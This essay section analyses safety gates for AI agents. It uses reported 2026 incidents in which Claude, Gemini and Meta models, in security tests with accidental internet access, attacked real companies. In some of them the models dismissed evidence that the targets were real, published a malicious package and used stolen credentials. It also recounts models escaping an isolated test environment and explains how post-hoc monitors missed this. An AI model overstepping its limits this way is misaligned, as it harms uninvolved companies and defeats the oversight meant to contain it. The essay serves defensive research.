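Better monitoring doesn't help with effects that happen outside the computer. Suppose an agent reads an invoice and emails the finance manager a summary saying that a supplier has changed its bank account. The manager is an approved recipient and the email contains no secrets, so the gate allows it. If the invoice was fraudulent, the manager may pay the wrong person, even though the agent broke no rules and its record ends with a permitted email.

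To account for the payment, the gate would need to model what the manager might do after reading the email. If that model included everything a person might do, the gate would refuse almost every email. Critics of Guaranteed Safe AI raised this difficulty about modeling human psychology. A company can add a second gate to its payment system that allows payments only to accounts in a verified register. That gate would stop this payment, but it would not apply if the manager read the same email and telephoned the bank.

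## Security tests in 2026 that reached real systems

A gate on an agent's tools can miss a connection that its engineers don't know exists. In 2026, AI models from Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into real companies' systems during security tests run on machines that had internet access by mistake. None of the three companies reported using a formal world model in these tests, so no proof failed, but the incidents show what one false assumption about the environment can lead to.

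### What the testers assumed

Anthropic and Google ran capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model receives a fictional scenario and has to break into a target machine to retrieve hidden information. Developers use such tests before a release to learn how dangerous a model's hacking skills are, so Anthropic switched off the safeguards that normally block attacks. Switching them off is safe only if the model cannot reach real systems.

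Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed the first cases on July 30. The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the security company that built the test environments, had left access open. Neither company knew it was open. The prompts set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag. In one exercise, the fictional target shared its name with a real website.

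Anthropic found these three incidents, which involved six runs, by reviewing 141,006 test runs. That search missed some transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

Other developers had used the same evaluator. ABC News' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026) quotes Meta as blaming a "misconfiguration" in Irregular's testing. Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May. In that case too, the fictional company had the same name as a real one, and internet access was open by accident.

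### What the models did with the evidence

Claude Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as a real company, but treated it as part of the exercise because the company was reachable from the test network and the name matched. It continued the attack in four runs and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of real data.

Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 real systems installed it. The model then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Early in the run, it had reasoned that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet was real. It then dismissed this concern, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026, which it took as proof that the setting was staged.

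An internal research model spent much time testing whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was in a replica of the whole internet. It later corrected this conclusion and immediately stopped the attack. When Anthropic reran the model from points in the same transcript, it usually continued the attack, so the stop may have been luck. In the fourth incident, the test had no working fallback, and an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

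In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had called its surroundings a simulation. By September it had changed its view. Researchers had shown fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual tool results from the run without the preceding context, and these copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. When researchers made the transcript's evidence that the system was real clearer, Mythos 5 did not meaningfully change its behaviour until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing.

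Google says Gemini stopped once it determined the systems belonged to real companies. According to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), Google does not consider the behaviour misaligned. That may be right, but Anthropic's first assessment was similarly mild, and a closer look at the transcripts did not support it.

Newer models behave better but are still not reliable. In a simulated copy of one such test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two later Claude models did so about 30% of the time. The later models always stated first, correctly, that the setting was simulated, so it is hard to say what they would do on the real internet.

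### What the companies changed

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic paused the tests and now asks every partner that tests unreleased models without the usual safeguards to follow new rules. Security tests run without internet access by default, and someone must verify the isolation before each evaluation. Testers must also confirm that the exercise can be solved, because a model that cannot reach its target tends to look elsewhere. A monitor watches the run and ends it if the model leaves the permitted scope.

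Another rule is that prompts should contain instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims, such as "You do not have internet access". The claim is an assumption about the environment, and a model that finds a working connection may infer that the connection is fake. The instruction is part of the specification and applies whether or not the connection is real.

Google said it had worked with its testing partner on changes to the procedures. Irregular said it had fixed the known problems and added safeguards. In August, Meta was still investigating and promised a report.

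### What a sound model would have required

Suppose a gate's abstract state records whether the test network is sealed or open. Until someone has checked, a sound description must include both possibilities:

{sealed, open}.

An attack on the target is harmless if the network is sealed but may hit a real company if it is open, so the gate blocks the test. Once engineers prove that the network is sealed, the description shrinks to {sealed} and the test can go ahead. If the network was sealed all along, the block was a false alarm that delayed the test for as long as the check took.

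A gate that relied on past frequencies could have reached the opposite decision. Six of the 141,006 runs were harmful, about one in 23,500, so a gate with a 1% limit on the risk of harm per run would have approved every run.

Evidence gathered during the run can also shrink the description, but only by ruling out states that could not have produced that evidence. A computer on the real internet in 2026 also shows the year 2026, so the date cannot rule out "open". The idea that the internet is a replica cannot rule it out either, because the real internet would look the same. Mythos 5 noted several times that its next step would work whether the environment was real or simulated, but a sound gate has to check whether the step would be *safe* in both cases.

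A failed attempt to load a website doesn't prove that an environment is isolated, because it tests only one route out of many. Isolation is easier to prove if the environment blocks everything by default. Anthropic's rules allow one outside connection, to the model itself, so engineers have a short list of exceptions to verify, though they still have to trust the blocking software.

Opus 4.7 knew that its target was real, so even a gate with a perfect model of the network would have stopped it only if the gate's specification forbade attacks on systems whose owners had not agreed to them. Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, call a task open to the extent that the conditions for a valid action still have to be settled during the task. The prompts left open which systems Claude was allowed to attack, and Claude decided to continue.

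### How soundness fails in an open world

A world model may lack a variable that matters. The testers treated the test environment's isolation as a fixed fact, so their plans didn't account for its failure. The target's name caused a similar problem. A description that records only the name fits both the fictional company and the real one, so a sound gate would have to refuse attacks on either. Engineers can add a variable for who owns the target, but they first have to realise that ownership matters.

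An assumption can also become false after someone checks it. For example, an invented company name is harmless until somebody registers it as a web address. Verifying isolation before each evaluation reduces this risk, but the runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours, long enough for someone to change a setting after the check. A runtime monitor can cover the rest of the run if it detects the change before the model does any damage.

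The hardest case is an environment that changes because of what the agent does. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability. A check before that test could have found the environment sealed, and the models would still have got out. A sound world model would have had to include the possibility that some unknown action opens the network. Past failure rates are a poor guide to this risk because the agent may be searching for such a vulnerability.

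Other people and their machines also react to what an agent does. Mythos 5 had no information about the security company. The company's scanner installed the package automatically, as it did with other packages from the repository. To approve such an upload, a gate would have to cover everything any computer on the internet might do with the file. The only practical over-approximation is to treat every upload of untrusted code to a public site as dangerous, which would also block agents from publishing useful software.

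### World models that measure their own error

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes that an agent should keep measuring the gap between its world model and reality and report this gap to the verifier. The paper is a research agenda without experiments. It builds on earlier work in which agents learn a simplified world model together with an estimate of its abstraction error, the difference between what the model predicts and what the real system does.

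In a simplified version of such a bound, a warehouse robot's task continues after each step with probability γ. Let d be the average error in the model's one-step predictions, measured as the largest difference between the real and predicted probability of any set of next abstract states. Let Δ be the average difference between the true and predicted risk of a collision before the task ends. Both averages are over the states the robot visits, and the bound requires the model to record correctly which states are collisions.

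The difference in risk has two sources, the error in the next prediction and the difference that remains from the next state onwards. Therefore

Δ ≤ γ(d + Δ), which gives Δ ≤ γd/(1 − γ).

If the task lasts 100 steps on average, γ is 0.99. With an average prediction error of 0.1%, the average error in the collision risk is then at most 9.9 percentage points. The engineer also has to estimate d from data and include a margin for sampling error, as with the slip rate.

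The step from one Δ to the other works only if the robot's next states have the same distribution as its current ones, so the robot must keep behaving as it did when the engineer collected the data. Delgrange acknowledges that current estimates of abstraction error often assume fixed data or a fully explored environment, and that they are conservative even then.

In Delgrange's example, a robot trained mainly in one corridor discovers a rarely visited shortcut. The world model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but forklifts use it. Suppose the shortcut accounted for one in 10,000 training steps and the model is completely wrong there. This error adds only 0.01 percentage points to d. If the robot then changes its policy and spends a tenth of its steps in the shortcut, the error adds 10 percentage points, and the bound on Δ exceeds 100%, which makes it uninformative.

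Delgrange wants the verifier to mark such a route as uncertified until the robot has enough data about it. The estimated error would also limit how far ahead the robot may plan with the model. This would handle the forklift, but, as with robust shields, the robot couldn't use the shortcut until someone had collected data there. Measured error also gives little information about an event that has never occurred, such as the first escape through an unknown vulnerability.

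Checking predictions against what happens looks more promising for the security tests. A world model that predicts no reply from outside the test network is wrong as soon as a real server answers, and that would have been a good time to stop the run. But the check has to be independent of the agent, because Mythos 5's reasoning dismissed such surprises. Anthropic found that new monitors that review a model's reasoning after a run would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Its new live monitors, which can block an action, caught the behaviour reliably.

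Delgrange also suggests that when a robot meets an unfamiliar situation, a language model could write a new world model as a program, and a verifier could check the program against the specification. This check can find plans that are unsafe in the program, but it can't detect a hazard that the program leaves out, such as a forklift.

### Does an impossibility proof rule out such gates?

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that no algorithm can certify that a general AI is safe and will stay safe. If the argument applied to gates on AI actions, better world models would not help.

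The paper assumes an AI that can run any computation and rewrite its own program without restriction. It defines safety as a property of what the program computes on every possible input. Its first theorem is that no verifier for all such systems can be at once infallible (never certifying an unsafe system), complete (certifying every safe one) and tractable (answering in a reasonable time).

The proof for unlimited inputs uses Rice's theorem. Restricting the AI to finite machines does not solve the verifier's problem, because no single algorithm can settle the question for every finite machine, and settling it for even one may take impossibly long.

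The theorem doesn't apply to a gate that may refuse safe actions, because such a gate isn't claimed to be complete. It can refuse any action it fails to prove safe in time. Gumbau Mezquita accepts this trade-off in discussing shields and systems that must attach a proof to each action. He notes that a system with this proof requirement cannot carry out legitimate actions whose proofs are too complex.

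The second theorem concerns self-modification. For certain update rules, no algorithm can decide for every program whether an update preserves its safety status. This is another case of Rice's theorem, because whether the next update keeps a program's status is a property of what the program computes. Here too, a gate could refuse every update that comes without a proof.

Gumbau Mezquita's stronger conclusion, that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have its safety certified for good, does not follow, as a small example shows. A program assigns a speed to each of the situations 0, 1, 2 and so on, and it is safe if no speed exceeds 100. If the speed for situation 0 is 7, the update rule produces a new program that assigns 200 to every situation. Otherwise, the new program gives each situation the speed that the old one gave the next situation.

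This rule meets the theorem's conditions because it turns some safe programs into unsafe ones and does not change a program that never answers. If a program's speeds start as 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, one update changes them to 1, 0, 1, 0, and the next changes them back. The behaviour never stops changing, but it is easy to prove that no speed ever exceeds 1. The theorem rules out a single method that settles every case, but it allows proofs about particular systems.

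A third result covers verifiers that judge a system only by its behaviour on a finite set of inputs and must approve it if all of that behaviour is correct. Such a verifier will approve some system that behaves well on those inputs and badly elsewhere. This is a real limit on testing, but Astrée analyses the program itself, and a gate checks each action when the AI proposes it. Gumbau Mezquita dismisses verifiers that withhold approval even when the observed behaviour is correct, because they either approve nothing or reject some safe system, but for a gate, rejecting a safe system is only a false alarm.

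The paper also notes that a system may act before its verifier finishes. A gate avoids this by holding each action until the check is complete and keeping the fallback in control until then.

The argument does count against a gate that the AI can alter. If every command has to pass through a fixed, verified gate, the proof holds however often the AI rewrites itself, because it doesn't depend on the AI's program. But if a rewrite can also change the gate or open a route around it, the proof no longer covers what the AI does next. OpenAI's models found such a route out of their test environment without rewriting themselves.
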